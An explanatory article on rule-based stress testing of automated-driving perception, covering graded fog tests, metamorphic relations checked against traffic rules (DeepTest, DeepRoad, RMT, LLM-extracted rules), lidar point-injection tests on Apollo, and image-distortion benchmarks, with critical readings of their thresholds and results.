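# Rule-based stress testing of driving perception systems: how tests at specified conditions find where they fail

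## What a rule-based stress test of a perception system is

A perception system is the set of sensors and software that detects what is around a vehicle and where it is. Driver-assistance functions and driverless cars both depend on one, since a car cannot brake for a pedestrian it has not detected. In a rule-based stress test, the tester specifies the test conditions and the criterion for failure before running the system. The conditions are usually a series of steps that get harder, for example through thicker fog, dimmer street lamps, darker clothing or a faulty sensor. The aim is to find the step at which the system fails.

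### From sensor readings to a list of objects

A camera supplies images. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points, and radar does a similar job with radio waves. Most automated vehicles carry more than one kind of sensor because each has its own weaknesses. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) explains that fog reduces the contrast of a camera image, weakens a laser pulse on its way out and back, and can send back a false echo from nearby droplets. Fog hardly affects automotive radar, because the radar's wavelength of about 4 millimetres is far larger than a droplet.

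Software turns these readings into a list of objects, each with a class (pedestrian, car, stop sign), a position and usually a speed. Detectors also give each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and engineers discard objects that score below a threshold they choose. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a threshold of 0.20 for stop signs. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) uses 0.25 for pedestrians. An object that scores 0.22 would count as detected at the 0.20 threshold but missed at 0.25.

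Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, sort perception errors by what is wrong with the object list. The list may omit a real object (a false negative) or include one that does not exist (a false positive). A false positive may make the car brake with nothing in front of it. The list may also give an object the wrong class, such as labeling a pedestrian as a cyclist. If it gives the wrong position or speed, the car misjudges how much room it has.

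Two more failures involve timing. A late detection leaves the car less distance in which to react, since at 50 km/h it covers almost 14 metres each second. A flickering detection comes and goes between camera frames, so the rest of the software keeps losing an object that is still there.

A perception system can fail even when no part is broken. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, lists missed and false detections, along with fog, rain and sunlight, among safety hazards "without system faults". Checking that every component works as built will therefore not find these hazards.

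### The parts of a test, in an invented example

Suppose a tester wants to know how thick fog must be before a car's camera software stops detecting a pedestrian. The example and its results are invented.

The first step is to define the system under test, which here is one front camera at a fixed height, with one version of the detection software and a confidence threshold of 0.5. Hoss and colleagues rightly count a sensor's mounting position as part of the system, since a result for one camera height may not hold for another.

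The next part is the baseline condition, the easy or standard case against which the tester compares the harder ones. Here it is a pedestrian standing 35 metres ahead in daylight and clear air. If the detector already fails at the baseline, its failures in fog are little evidence of fog's effect. *PsyPhy* (RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer, 2016) adapted methods for measuring human eyesight to image-recognition software. For each model's baseline, it used the view of an object that the model recognised most strongly, so any change to the image could only weaken the response or leave it unchanged.

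A factor is a condition the tester changes, and a level is one setting of it. The factor here is fog density, at five levels: clear air, then visibility of 200, 100, 50 and 25 metres. Visibility is the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value, a definition Panwar and colleagues also use. Contrast decays exponentially with distance, so at visibility *V* the share left at distance *d* is 20 to the power −*d*/*V*. A pedestrian 35 metres away therefore keeps 35% of their clear-air contrast when visibility is 100 metres, and 1.5% when it is 25 metres. Stating levels in physical units lets someone else reproduce them, which labels like "light fog" and "heavy fog" do not.

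Only the fog should change between levels. That is nearly impossible on a real road, because light and traffic change along with the fog, and testers can't control its density. They often simulate fog or add it to existing images instead. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two risks of this approach. A simulation that is easier than real conditions hides failures and creates false confidence, while flaws in the simulation itself raise false alarms about failures that no real car would show.

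The pass rule is the stated criterion that decides whether an output counts as a failure; software testers call it an oracle. In the example, the detector passes if it reports a pedestrian within 1 metre of the true position in ten consecutive frames. The 35 metres come from the car's stopping distance, which Vassilev and colleagues compute as

*s* × *r* / 3.6 + *s*² / (250 × *f*),

where *s* is speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction of the road. At 50 km/h, with a one-second reaction and a friction of 0.5, the car needs 34 metres. A detector that fails at 35 metres has therefore left the car almost no room to stop.

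Each clause of the rule guards against a particular failure. The ten frames catch flickering, and the 1-metre limit stops a box drawn around a lamp post from counting as a pedestrian. False objects would still get through, though. A detector that reported a pedestrian at that spot in every image would pass at all five levels, so the tester also needs foggy scenes with nobody in them. (Where nobody knows the right output, a tester can instead state how the output should change when the input changes, a device called a metamorphic relation.)

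Running a fixed detector on the same image repeatedly adds nothing, because it normally returns the same output each time. The tester instead uses, say, twenty scenes with different pedestrians and backgrounds, and runs the same twenty at every level. Simulations of a whole car can end differently even when the set-up is identical, so repeating them gives the tester new information.

The last part is the reported result, level by level:

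| Visibility | Contrast left at 35 m | Passes out of 20 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | about 100% | 20 |
| 200 m | 59% | 19 |
| 100 m | 35% | 17 |
| 50 m | 12% | 4 |
| 25 m | 1.5% | 0 |

The failure boundary is the level at which the system goes from mostly passing to mostly failing. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) places it where the success rate crosses one half. Linear interpolation between the third and fourth rows puts the boundary at a visibility of about 73 metres, but this estimate is rough because each level has only twenty scenes. The detector already failed on three of twenty pedestrians at 100 metres, where visibility is better than at the boundary, so the boundary should not be read as a safety limit.

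Testing only the hardest level saves effort but can miss failures at easier levels. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight openly available autopilots and found that, for most of them, a pass in a critical situation did not guarantee a pass in a less critical one.

### What an average hides

The more common way to evaluate a detector is to run it on a large set of recorded images and report one figure, such as the share of pedestrians it found. Suppose the invented detector is run on recordings of 1,000 pedestrians, 970 of them in clear air, 20 at a visibility of 200 metres, 6 at 100 metres, 3 at 50 metres and 1 at 25 metres. At the success rates in the table, it would find 99.5% of them. A second detector that missed one pedestrian in 200 at random, in any weather, would get the same score, even though the first is dangerous in fog and reliable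 otherwise.

Real recordings can be at least this lopsided. Hüger examined 1,000 frames from a public driving dataset and found two night scenes and three frames with strong glare. A random draw of 200 frames contained no night scenes. Hüger then picked 200 frames using a written list of risky conditions, such as pedestrians partly hidden by vehicles. The share of frames with a missed pedestrian in a risky condition rose from 34% to 98.5%. Much of that increase follows from the definition, since 634 of the 1,000 frames matched no risky condition and could not count however badly the detector did. The night scenes are better evidence that selecting from existing recordings is not enough. Choosing by risk still produced only two, because the recordings contained no more, so testing a detector properly in darkness requires creating more night scenes.

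A stress test also needs conditions between good weather and bad, because performance can drop sharply within a narrow range. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested drone-detection software while increasing fog density in small steps. The detection score fell from 0.492 to 0.114 over the whole range, but most of the loss came in a narrow band of light to moderate fog. Testing only the two ends of the range would have made the decline look steady. The software located the drones it still detected about as accurately as before. The others had fallen below the confidence threshold, so the position error, measured only on the remaining detections, did not reveal the missed drones.

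### Rules, chance and search

A written rule can set a test's conditions, define what counts as failure, or do both, and many tests use a rule for only one. Panwar and colleagues supply driving scenes at three set fog densities and let others decide what counts as failure. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, describe the reverse, which they also call stress testing. They feed random combinations of valid and invalid values into a robot's software while a separate monitor checks for unsafe behaviour. The method has exposed defects that long field trials missed, such as software mishandling clock readings that jump or run backwards, but it does not show how performance declines as one condition worsens.

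Random testing can estimate how often failures happen if the sample resembles real driving. A stress test cannot, because the tester chooses how much fog to include. But random testing can require a great deal of driving. Koopman and Wagner used New York's taxis as a benchmark, at one critical crash per 134 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it does at least as well, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 401 million miles without a critical crash, and they call even that figure optimistic.

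Automated search also judges results by a written rule, but an algorithm chooses each new condition based on earlier results, aiming to find failures. It can find combinations of conditions that no tester would have listed. The failures alone do not show how often they occur on the road or the level at which they begin. The line between search and a written schedule is not perfectly sharp. RichardWebster and colleagues note that eyesight tests use either levels set in advance or levels adapted to the subject's answers.

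### The detector and the whole car

The fog example is a component-level test, which evaluates the perception software alone by what it detects. A system-level test evaluates the whole vehicle, or its full software, by how it drives. A system-level version of the example might test automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car by itself when it detects an imminent collision. The car would drive towards a pedestrian dummy at 50 km/h in the same five fog conditions, and testers would check whether it stops in time. It might pass even if the camera misses the dummy, because radar detects it, or fail even if the camera detects the dummy promptly, because the car brakes too late.

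Studies of networks that steer directly from camera images show that tests on recorded data and tests in which the network drives can give very different results. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compares two models with similar average errors on recorded driving. In simulation, one crashed in every trial, typically by mistiming a turn, while the other completed most of its drives. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) likewise reports that tests on fixed data missed many safety violations that appeared once the network was driving. Part of the reason is that a small steering error changes the next camera image, and errors can build up. These networks are not object detectors, so the gap may be a different size for detectors, but the same feedback exists in any car that acts on its sensor data.

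System-level tests give less detail about how perception failed. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, put cubes of varying size in a vehicle's path and judged its perception by whether the vehicle crashed or stopped safely. That outcome matters more than a confidence score, but a crash alone does not show whether the software missed the cube, misplaced it or reported it too late.

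At either level, the meaning of a failure depends on the operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. The European Commission's legal definition, which follows the wording of the industry standard SAE J3016, includes restrictions on weather, place and time of day. Li and colleagues warn of false rejection, where a tester fails a vehicle in a situation it was not designed to handle. In the invented test, a miss at 25 metres' visibility is not a defect in a car whose domain ends at 100 metres, provided the car recognises such fog and does not drive in it. The three failures out of 20 at 100 metres are harder to excuse, because the car is still supposed to work at that visibility.

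## Checking driving models against written traffic rules

In the fog example, the tester knew the right answer because they had placed the pedestrian, but often there is no single right answer. Suppose a tester takes a photograph of an open road, recorded while a human drove along it at 50 km/h, and pastes a pedestrian onto the edge of the road. Nobody drove through the edited scene, so it has no recorded speed, and ten careful drivers would probably name several different speeds for it. If a network outputs 44 km/h for the edited photograph, the tester has no correct speed to compare it with.

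A metamorphic relation gets round this by comparing two outputs of the same system. The usual illustration is a program that computes sines. A tester without a table of sines cannot say whether the program's answer for 1.3 is correct. But the sine function repeats every 2π, so a correct program must satisfy

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + 2π)

for every *x*. The tester runs the program on 1.3 and again on 1.3 + 2π. If the answers differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault. The relation need not be an equation. Adding a price limit to a hotel search, for instance, should return a subset of the original results.

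Passing such a test proves much less than failing it. A program that returned zero for every number would satisfy the sine relation perfectly.

### Early tests: the output should stay the same

The first tools for testing driving networks used only relations in which the output should not change when the input does. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017) changed the brightness of road photographs, blurred or rotated them, or added fog and rain, then gave them to three networks that steer from camera images. Rain does not move the road, so the steering angle should stay about the same.

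"About" is where the difficulty lies. A strict relation flags harmless differences, and a loose one lets dangerous differences through. Tian and colleagues tied the tolerance to each network's ordinary error, and counted a violation when

(*θ*<sub>human</sub> − *θ*<sub>edited</sub>)² > *λ* × MSE.

Here *θ*<sub>human</sub> is the angle the human driver chose in the original scene, *θ*<sub>edited</sub> is the network's angle for the altered image, MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images, and *λ* is a number the tester picks. The tests found thousands of violations. The images that broke the rule had a mean squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.035 for their originals. That gap is weaker evidence than it looks because the rule selects images with large errors.

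In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argued that DeepTest's images were too unrealistic for a tester to tell whether a violation came from the driving network or from the test. The fog looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and the rain like lines drawn across the scene. They trained a generative network on YouTube footage of driving in heavy snow and rain, and used it to redraw sunny scenes in those conditions. The relation they tested was again that the steering angle should stay nearly the same, and they too found thousands of violations in three driving networks.

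Testers still use relations of this kind, including for software that detects objects. In *TigAug* (2025), a traffic-light detector should report the same lights after the tester adds synthetic weather to the image. But a relation that only requires the output to stay the same has the weakness of the sine example, because a network that ignored its camera would pass. It also doesn't suit most traffic rules, which tell drivers when to do something different.

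### From an English sentence to a pair of images

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built RMT, a tool they revised until 2022. It accepts relations of both kinds. The tester writes a rule in English, with an if clause describing a change to the scene and a then clause describing how the car should respond. One of their rules begins "if a pedestrian appears on the roadside" and requires that "the ego-vehicle [the car under test] should slow down at least 30%".

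RMT's parser splits the sentence into its two clauses and works out the grammar of each. In the if clause, "pedestrian" is the subject of "appears", and "roadside" is the place. The parser then compares the nouns with a fixed list of scene elements, which covers the road and its signs, objects such as vehicles, trees and buildings, and the weather and time of day. A noun matches when a dictionary-based similarity score exceeds 0.75. "Person" scores 0.89 against "pedestrian", so the tester could have used either word. The verb has to match one of three edits (add, remove or replace), and "appears" matches "add".

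From the then clause the parser takes a direction ("slow" means decrease), a qualifier ("at least") and an amount. It assembles them into the pass rule

(*x*₁ − *x*₂) / *x*₁ ≥ 30%,

where *x*₁ is the speed the network predicts for the original image and *x*₂ the speed it predicts for the edited one.

RMT then edits photographs from A2D2, a public driving dataset in which each pixel has a label such as road, sky or car. To add a pedestrian, it cuts one out of one photograph and slides the cut-out sideways across another until its bottom-left corner leaves the pixels labelled as road. It skips photographs in which something already stands at that spot. To erase lane lines or turn buildings into trees, RMT changes the pixel labels and uses a generative network to redraw the scene from the new labels. Another network turns daytime scenes into night scenes.

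The last step is to run the driving network on both photographs and apply the pass rule. If the network predicts 50 km/h for the original, it must predict 35 km/h or less for the one with the pedestrian.

Deng and colleagues tested Epoch, a network from a public self-driving contest, and VGG16 and Resnet101, two general image-recognition designs that they adapted to driving. Each network predicts a speed or a steering angle from one still image. None of them was driving a car, so "slow down" means only that the predicted speed is lower for the second photograph. The networks also do not list the objects in an image, so a predicted speed that stays too high does not show whether the network missed the pedestrian or detected the pedestrian but gave that information too little weight.

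### Violations, rule by rule

The test used 942 photographs and seven rules. Deng and colleagues report 3,846 new images and 2,184 violations for Epoch, 1,314 for VGG16 and 941 for Resnet101. The violation totals should be divided by 3,846, the number of pairs across all seven rules, rather than by 942, because one photograph could serve several rules and only the rule about night could use all of them.

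| Rule | Pairs | Epoch | VGG16 | Resnet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pedestrian at roadside: slow down | 532 | 55.3% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| 2. Speed-limit sign at roadside: slow down | 425 | 57.4% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| 3. Pedestrian at roadside: slow down at least 30% | 532 | 97.9% | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| 4. Pedestrian at roadside, then closer: slow down, then slow down more | 335 | 71.3% | 34.3% | 22.1% |
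| 5. Lane lines removed: same steering | 476 | 0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| 6. Buildings replaced with trees: same steering | 604 | 1.5% | 42.4% | 0% |
| 7. Day becomes night: slow down | 942 | 93.1% | 29.0% | 24.0% |
| All rules | 3,846 | 56.8% | 34.2% | 24.5% |

The overall rates in the bottom row depend heavily on which rules the tester included. Rule 3 accounts for 510 of Resnet101's 941 violations, and without it that network's overall rate drops from 24.5% to 13.0%. Rule 3 also uses the same edit as Rule 1, so 532 images apparently appear twice in the total of 3,846.

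The three networks perform similarly on ordinary test images, with average steering errors between 2.65 and 2.73 degrees, but their results on individual rules differ. When a pedestrian appeared, Epoch's predicted speed failed to fall in 55% of pairs, roughly what one would expect if the pedestrian had no systematic effect. At night it failed to fall in 93%. Yet Epoch kept its steering almost perfectly steady under Rules 5 and 6, where VGG16 often did not. Testing only sameness relations would have ranked Epoch about level with Resnet101 and missed its worst behaviour.

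VGG16's failures under Rule 5 may not be faults. Deng and colleagues wrote that rule themselves and did not base it on a traffic code. VGG16 also seems to steer partly by lane lines, as human drivers do.

Rule 4 deals with networks that pass by luck. Pasting a patch of pixels into a photograph may slightly lower the predicted speed, whatever the patch shows. Requiring a further drop when the pedestrian is closer makes a lucky pass less likely, and VGG16's violation rate rose from 8.6% to 34.3% under this rule. Part of that rise is automatic, because the network now has two conditions to meet. The same caution applies to the finding that combined rules expose more faults than simple ones. Resnet101's rate rose from 14.8% to 59.5% when Deng and colleagues added a second, closer sign to Rule 2, but networks will nearly always fail a stricter test more often.

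### How much the threshold decides

The 30% figure doesn't come from a traffic code. The New South Wales handbook behind the pedestrian rule tells drivers to slow down and prepare to stop, but doesn't specify how much to slow down, so Deng and colleagues tried several thresholds. Resnet101 broke the rule in 12.8% of pairs when any reduction in speed was enough, and in 88.9% when the reduction had to be at least 10%. Raising the threshold from 10% to 30% added only seven more percentage points.

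The network usually lowers its speed when a pedestrian appears, but by very little. Both results are needed to show this. The 30% result alone would suggest that the network doesn't respond to pedestrians. The first result alone would suggest that it responds well, although a network that slowed only from 50 km/h to 49.9 km/h would have passed that test.

Sameness relations are just as sensitive to the tolerance. For steering, Deng and colleagues allowed a change of 1.39 degrees, about half the networks' average error. Their statement that larger tolerances made little difference holds for Epoch and Resnet101, which hardly ever failed, but not for VGG16. Its failure rate under Rule 6 fell from 42.4% to 5.5% as they relaxed the tolerance from 10% to 50%.

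Later work on a larger scale also found that the violation rate depends on the threshold. In *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving* (November 2025), Liu, Luu and colleagues applied 75 relations to steering networks, using 5,615 photographs. One network's average violation rate fell from 37.8% at the lowest threshold to 0.4% at the highest, a threshold twenty times larger. For object detection, *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) warns that requiring identical detections causes many false alarms, because the reported positions shift slightly between images.

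A violation rate means little on its own, and the objection that thresholds are arbitrary is largely right about published totals, but it applies less to comparisons between networks. At every threshold Deng and colleagues tried, from 0 to 50%, Epoch broke the night rule most often and Resnet101 least often. A tester can also report the whole curve, as in the fog example, to show where the network goes from passing to failing.

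### Whether the images are to blame

The other half of the objection, which DeepRoad raised against DeepTest, is that the fault may lie in the test image rather than the network. To check this, Deng and colleagues recruited 64 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and excluded those with less than a year's driving experience. The drivers looked at 345 pairs of images along with VGG16's predictions, without knowing which predictions had broken a rule. For each pair, they rated from 1 to 7 how real the edited image looked and how reasonable the new prediction was.

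The edited images scored fairly well. Those with added pedestrians and signs scored about 6, and those with missing lane lines or artificial night scored above 5. Images in which buildings were replaced with trees scored lowest, at about 4.7, and this edit also disrupted VGG16's steering most. Poor image quality may contribute to VGG16's violations but cannot fully explain them, because Epoch and Resnet101 almost never failed on the same images.

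The verdicts on the predictions agreed much less with drivers' judgments. If the pass rules were sound, drivers should have found the flagged predictions unreasonable, but they gave them a median rating of 6, close to the top of the scale, under Rules 1, 2, 3 and 5. Ratings of flagged predictions dropped only under Rules 6 and 7, to averages of 4 and 5, which still don't show that drivers found them unreasonable. Deng and colleagues conclude that drivers saw the violations as likely errors, but their figures do not support this.

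The sample was poorly suited to the purpose, as they partly acknowledge. Only about 5% of the pedestrian pairs and 7% of the lane-line pairs were violations, so those medians come from only a few cases. Agreement among the drivers was also modest, at 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Deng and colleagues must have arrived at that 5% by sorting the pedestrian images by the laxer rule, under which any reduction in speed passes, because VGG16 breaks the 30% rule in almost 96% of pairs. The drivers gave the passing predictions a median rating of 6 as well, yet in nearly nine pairs out of ten, VGG16 had lowered its speed by less than 10% or not at all. Drivers apparently did not think someone standing at the roadside required a 30% cut. On this evidence, the threshold in Rule 3 is too strict, at least for still photographs in which nobody is stepping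 into the road.

A more direct check on image quality is to draw the same weather in several ways. Deng and colleagues added rain to all 942 photographs using DeepTest's method, DeepRoad's method and a newer generative network, and required the steering to stay the same. VGG16 failed in 53%, 57% and 58% of pairs, respectively, while the other two driving networks never failed in more than about 2%. The failure rate depended far more on the driving network than on the rain method, which is good evidence that VGG16 has a real weakness. However, the three methods could still share a flaw, and the rain method did matter in a second comparison on 532 photographs, where Resnet101's violation rate was 37% with DeepTest's rain and 53% with DeepRoad's.

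Software can remove some bad images before the test. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) compared an automatic filter with human judgement on whether an edited image kept the shape and direction of the road. The filter wrongly accepted 3% of images and wrongly discarded 18% of the valid ones. For avoiding false alarms, it is better to discard valid images than to accept invalid ones. But an image that keeps the road's shape and direction can still be wrong in other ways, such as the lighting.

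The fullest manual count of how many violations are real faults comes from research on language models, not driving. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that 62% of the 967 violations checked were real faults. Faulty edits to the input were the most common cause of false alarms. The share of real faults may differ for driving images, but there is no obvious reason for it to be much higher.

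A flawed edit to a test scene can still reveal a real fault. Researchers at a Fraunhofer centre in Maryland rotated the surroundings of a simulated drone, expecting it to land equally well facing any direction. It had trouble in some orientations because the researchers had not rotated the sun, so a shadow fell across the landing pad. Their assumption was wrong because the scenes were not equivalent, but the drone's vision system did have a problem with shadows, and they replaced its sensor with a sturdier one.

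### Stray lidar points and a lane-keeping bug

Two researchers took a relation that needs no realistic photograph or percentage directly from the design of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. According to Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* documentation, the software uses a detailed map to mark out the drivable area and removes lidar points outside it before looking for obstacles. Adding a few points outside that area should therefore make no difference, and the software should still find every obstacle it found in the original point cloud.

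The researchers took 1,000 recorded lidar frames and added random points outside the drivable area of each. To keep the check simple, they counted a violation only when the total number of detected obstacles fell. This happened in 27 frames with 10 extra points, in 121 frames with 100 points and in 335 frames with 1,000 points. A frame normally held more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was under 1%. In one frame, the system no longer detected a pedestrian after 10 points were added.

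The objections to RMT mostly don't apply here. The relation follows from the software's own specification, and no one has to choose a tolerance to decide whether an obstacle was lost. Airborne particles and sensor noise do produce stray points, although purely random scatter imitates them only crudely. The researchers counted obstacles instead of matching them one by one, which probably understated the violations, since a new false obstacle could offset a lost real one. But some of the lost obstacles may have been false detections to begin with.

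The Apollo test left out radar and stopped before the stage that tracks obstacles from one frame to the next. Either might have made up for the missed detections, so the result does not show that an Apollo car would have overlooked an obstacle in a third of such frames. This component-level test did find a fault, which Baidu confirmed. Liu and colleagues note that the researchers reported the fault eight days before an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road in March 2018. The Uber car ran different software, so the timing is no evidence about the cause of her death.

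Systems other than Apollo were also fragile. *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (2024) tested five lidar detectors, including one from Apollo, and found that removing as few as two points could noticeably worsen detection.

Testers can also apply a relation to driving behaviour in simulation. In *Enhancing Euro NCAP Standards with Metamorphic Testing*, Iqbal, Han and colleagues (2021) examined a lane-keeping function supplied with the engineering program MATLAB. The function passed all 40 ready-made scenarios based on the tests of Euro NCAP, the European body that rates the safety of new cars. They then applied one relation, which was that a geometric transformation of the scene, such as turning the whole road to face another way, should leave the driving equivalent. This immediately exposed a bug, which the MATLAB team confirmed and corrected.

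This bug shows how a system can pass every scenario on a list and still fail a variation that nobody would think to include, because the two roads are the same to a human driver. It is only one bug in one function, so it cannot show that metamorphic relations are better than standard scenarios in general.

When a relation breaks in a simulated test, the simulator may also be at fault. *Validating autonomous driving*, Zhang's 2025 doctoral thesis, applied relations to driving simulators and found serious bugs in two, including CARLA, which many researchers use. The thesis also treats some violations as signs that the tester has misunderstood the system. The confirmations from Baidu and MATLAB are therefore valuable, because in both cases the people responsible for the software agreed that the fault was theirs.

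### Rules extracted by language models

RMT automates everything except the rule, which a person still has to write. A framework from October 2025 uses large language models to write the rules too. One model reads a passage of the German or Californian traffic rules and rewrites it in the form "given a situation, when something changes, then the car should respond in a certain way." It may use only scene elements from a set list, much like RMT's. A second model describes a recorded road scene, and a third picks a stored rule that suits it. Image-editing software then makes the change.

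Human reviewers agreed or strongly agreed with 93.3% of the extracted German rules and 94.4% of the Californian ones. They objected to one rule that required the car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, which makes no sense if the car is already driving at 40 km/h. Another rule had the car keep its current speed at a green light, even if it was standing still. The framework avoids these problems by applying such rules only to scenes where they fit. Deng and colleagues' Rule 2, about speed-limit signs, has the same defect but no such safeguard.

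Making the images was harder than writing the rules. Only 40.7% of the German test cases and 47.9% of the Californian ones passed the framework's own validity checks, usually because the editing software had not made the requested change properly. Test cases based on expert-written rules had the same problem, with 50.4% of the German cases and 38.8% of the Californian ones valid. The framework's valid cases were more varied, with 46 kinds of change, including dust storms and crashed cars, compared with 9 for the expert rules.

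Six driving networks broke the extracted rules in 9% to 28% of cases and the expert rules in 5% to 16%. Every network broke the extracted rules more often in both places. The developers' headline improvement of up to 20.55 percentage points is over a weaker language-model method. The largest improvement over the expert rules was about 14 points.

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses violations to help choose the next test. False alarms do more harm in this approach because each one can misdirect the search.

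False alarms are still common. Fifteen licensed drivers judged 118 of the new framework's valid cases and agreed with the rule in 66.2% of them, compared with about half expected by chance. Of the cases flagged as violations, drivers agreed with roughly two in three, close to the 62% in the language-model study. In one disputed case, the editing software had added snow and the network kept its speed. This was a violation under the rule, but drivers thought the road looked safe enough.

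Drivers also objected to about a third of the cases the network passed. In one, the edit added a red light and the network predicted a lower speed. This satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected the car to stop.

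## Corrupting camera and lidar data

DeepTest blurred road photographs or changed their brightness, then checked whether a network's steering stayed the same. A distortion test makes similar changes at increasing strengths and records how far performance falls at each one. The objects in the scene stay the same and don't move, so the original labels are still correct.

### How to build a distortion test

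Clean data are the baseline. The tester then applies one distortion, such as blur, to the same data at every severity before moving on to the next distortion. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), which describes a software library for these tests, specifies each distortion by its type, intensity and random seed. The seed lets another tester reproduce the same noise.

Synthetic rain is a typical distortion. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, draw slanted streaks across an image to imitate rain on the lens. Pixels outside the streaks keep their brightness. A pixel under a streak changes from brightness *I* to

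*I*′ = *t* × *I* + (1 − *t*) × *N*,

where *t* is the streak's transparency, between 0 and 1, and *N* is random noise. Take a pixel with a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Under a streak with a transparency of 0.7 and a noise value of 20, it becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 20 = 146. Longer, denser or less transparent streaks make the rain more severe. The noise stands in for the way a drop bends light, but only crudely, since a real drop shows a warped view of the scene.

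Distortions of lidar data remove points, move them or add false ones. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, imitate fog, rain and snow partly by deleting points at random. A point at distance *d* survives with probability

e<sup>−*αd*</sup>,

where a higher *α* means worse weather. If *α* is 0.02 per metre, 82% of the points at 10 metres survive but only 37% of those at 50 metres. Here *α* is simply a severity setting, which the study does not tie to a measured visibility or rate of rainfall.

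To compare distortions, the tester can calculate the relative drop in performance,

(*P*<sub>clean</sub> − *P*<sub>distorted</sub>) / *P*<sub>clean</sub>,

where *P* is whatever score the test uses. A system that scores 0.66 on clean images and 0.20 on distorted ones has lost (0.66 − 0.20) / 0.66, or 70%, of its performance.

### Thirty-two distortions and two driver-assistance systems

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, tried to cover every distortion in common use. They worked through a ranked list of papers until ten in a row added nothing new, and found 38 kinds. They dropped five that could make an image useless for driving, such as rotations that turn the road upside down. They also dropped zoom blur because it took 96 milliseconds per image, while the faster of their two simulators produced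 a new frame every 33 milliseconds.

The researchers set the severity levels by eye. They strengthened each distortion until they could no longer understand the scene, took the strength just before that point as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. Level 3 of blur and level 3 of noise therefore have no measurable quantity in common. A failure at level 3 of synthetic fog also cannot be compared with an operational design domain limit of 100 metres' visibility. This is the main weakness of distortion tests, and nearly all of them have it.

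The component-level test used SegFormer, a network that labels every pixel of an image as road, vehicle and so on. The images came from Virtual KITTI, a computer-generated driving dataset. The network's score is intersection over union (IoU), the area where its labels and the true labels overlap, divided by the total area that either covers. If a car fills 100 pixels and the network labels 100 pixels as car, 80 of them correctly, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67.

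The system-level test used DAVE-2, a network that sets the steering and throttle directly from camera images. For each distortion, DAVE-2 drove ten roads at each of the five severities, making 50 drives in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds. With clean images, DAVE-2 completed every drive.

| Distortion | SegFormer's average IoU (clean: 0.66) | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
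|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Sample pairing (two regions of the image blended) | 0.41 | 54% | 90% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Phase scrambling | 0.50 | 56% | 46% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Increased saturation | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

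Impulse noise and sample pairing harmed SegFormer the most. At the highest severity, sample pairing cut its IoU to 0.20, the 70% drop in the example above. The averages in the table don't show how much the score depends on severity. SegFormer scored 0.67 in the mildest fog and 0.29 in the harshest.

DAVE-2 drove almost normally through impulse noise. In Udacity, the worst distortions were shifting the whole image, false colour and snow, in that order. Only 20% of drives succeeded with the shifted image. In Donkey Car, the worst were phase scrambling, increased saturation and rescaling the image, each with 46% of drives successful. According to the study, all the distortions exposed failures, but zigzag lines only made DAVE-2's steering less steady. They caused no failed drives in either simulator and did not lower SegFormer's score.

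The component-level and system-level rankings agree very little. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Across the 31 distortions that both networks faced, the published averages for SegFormer's IoU and DAVE-2's completion rate have a rank correlation of 0.04 in Udacity and −0.31 in Donkey Car. The completion-rate rankings in the two simulators match much more closely, with a correlation of 0.57, even though DAVE-2 was trained separately for each simulator.

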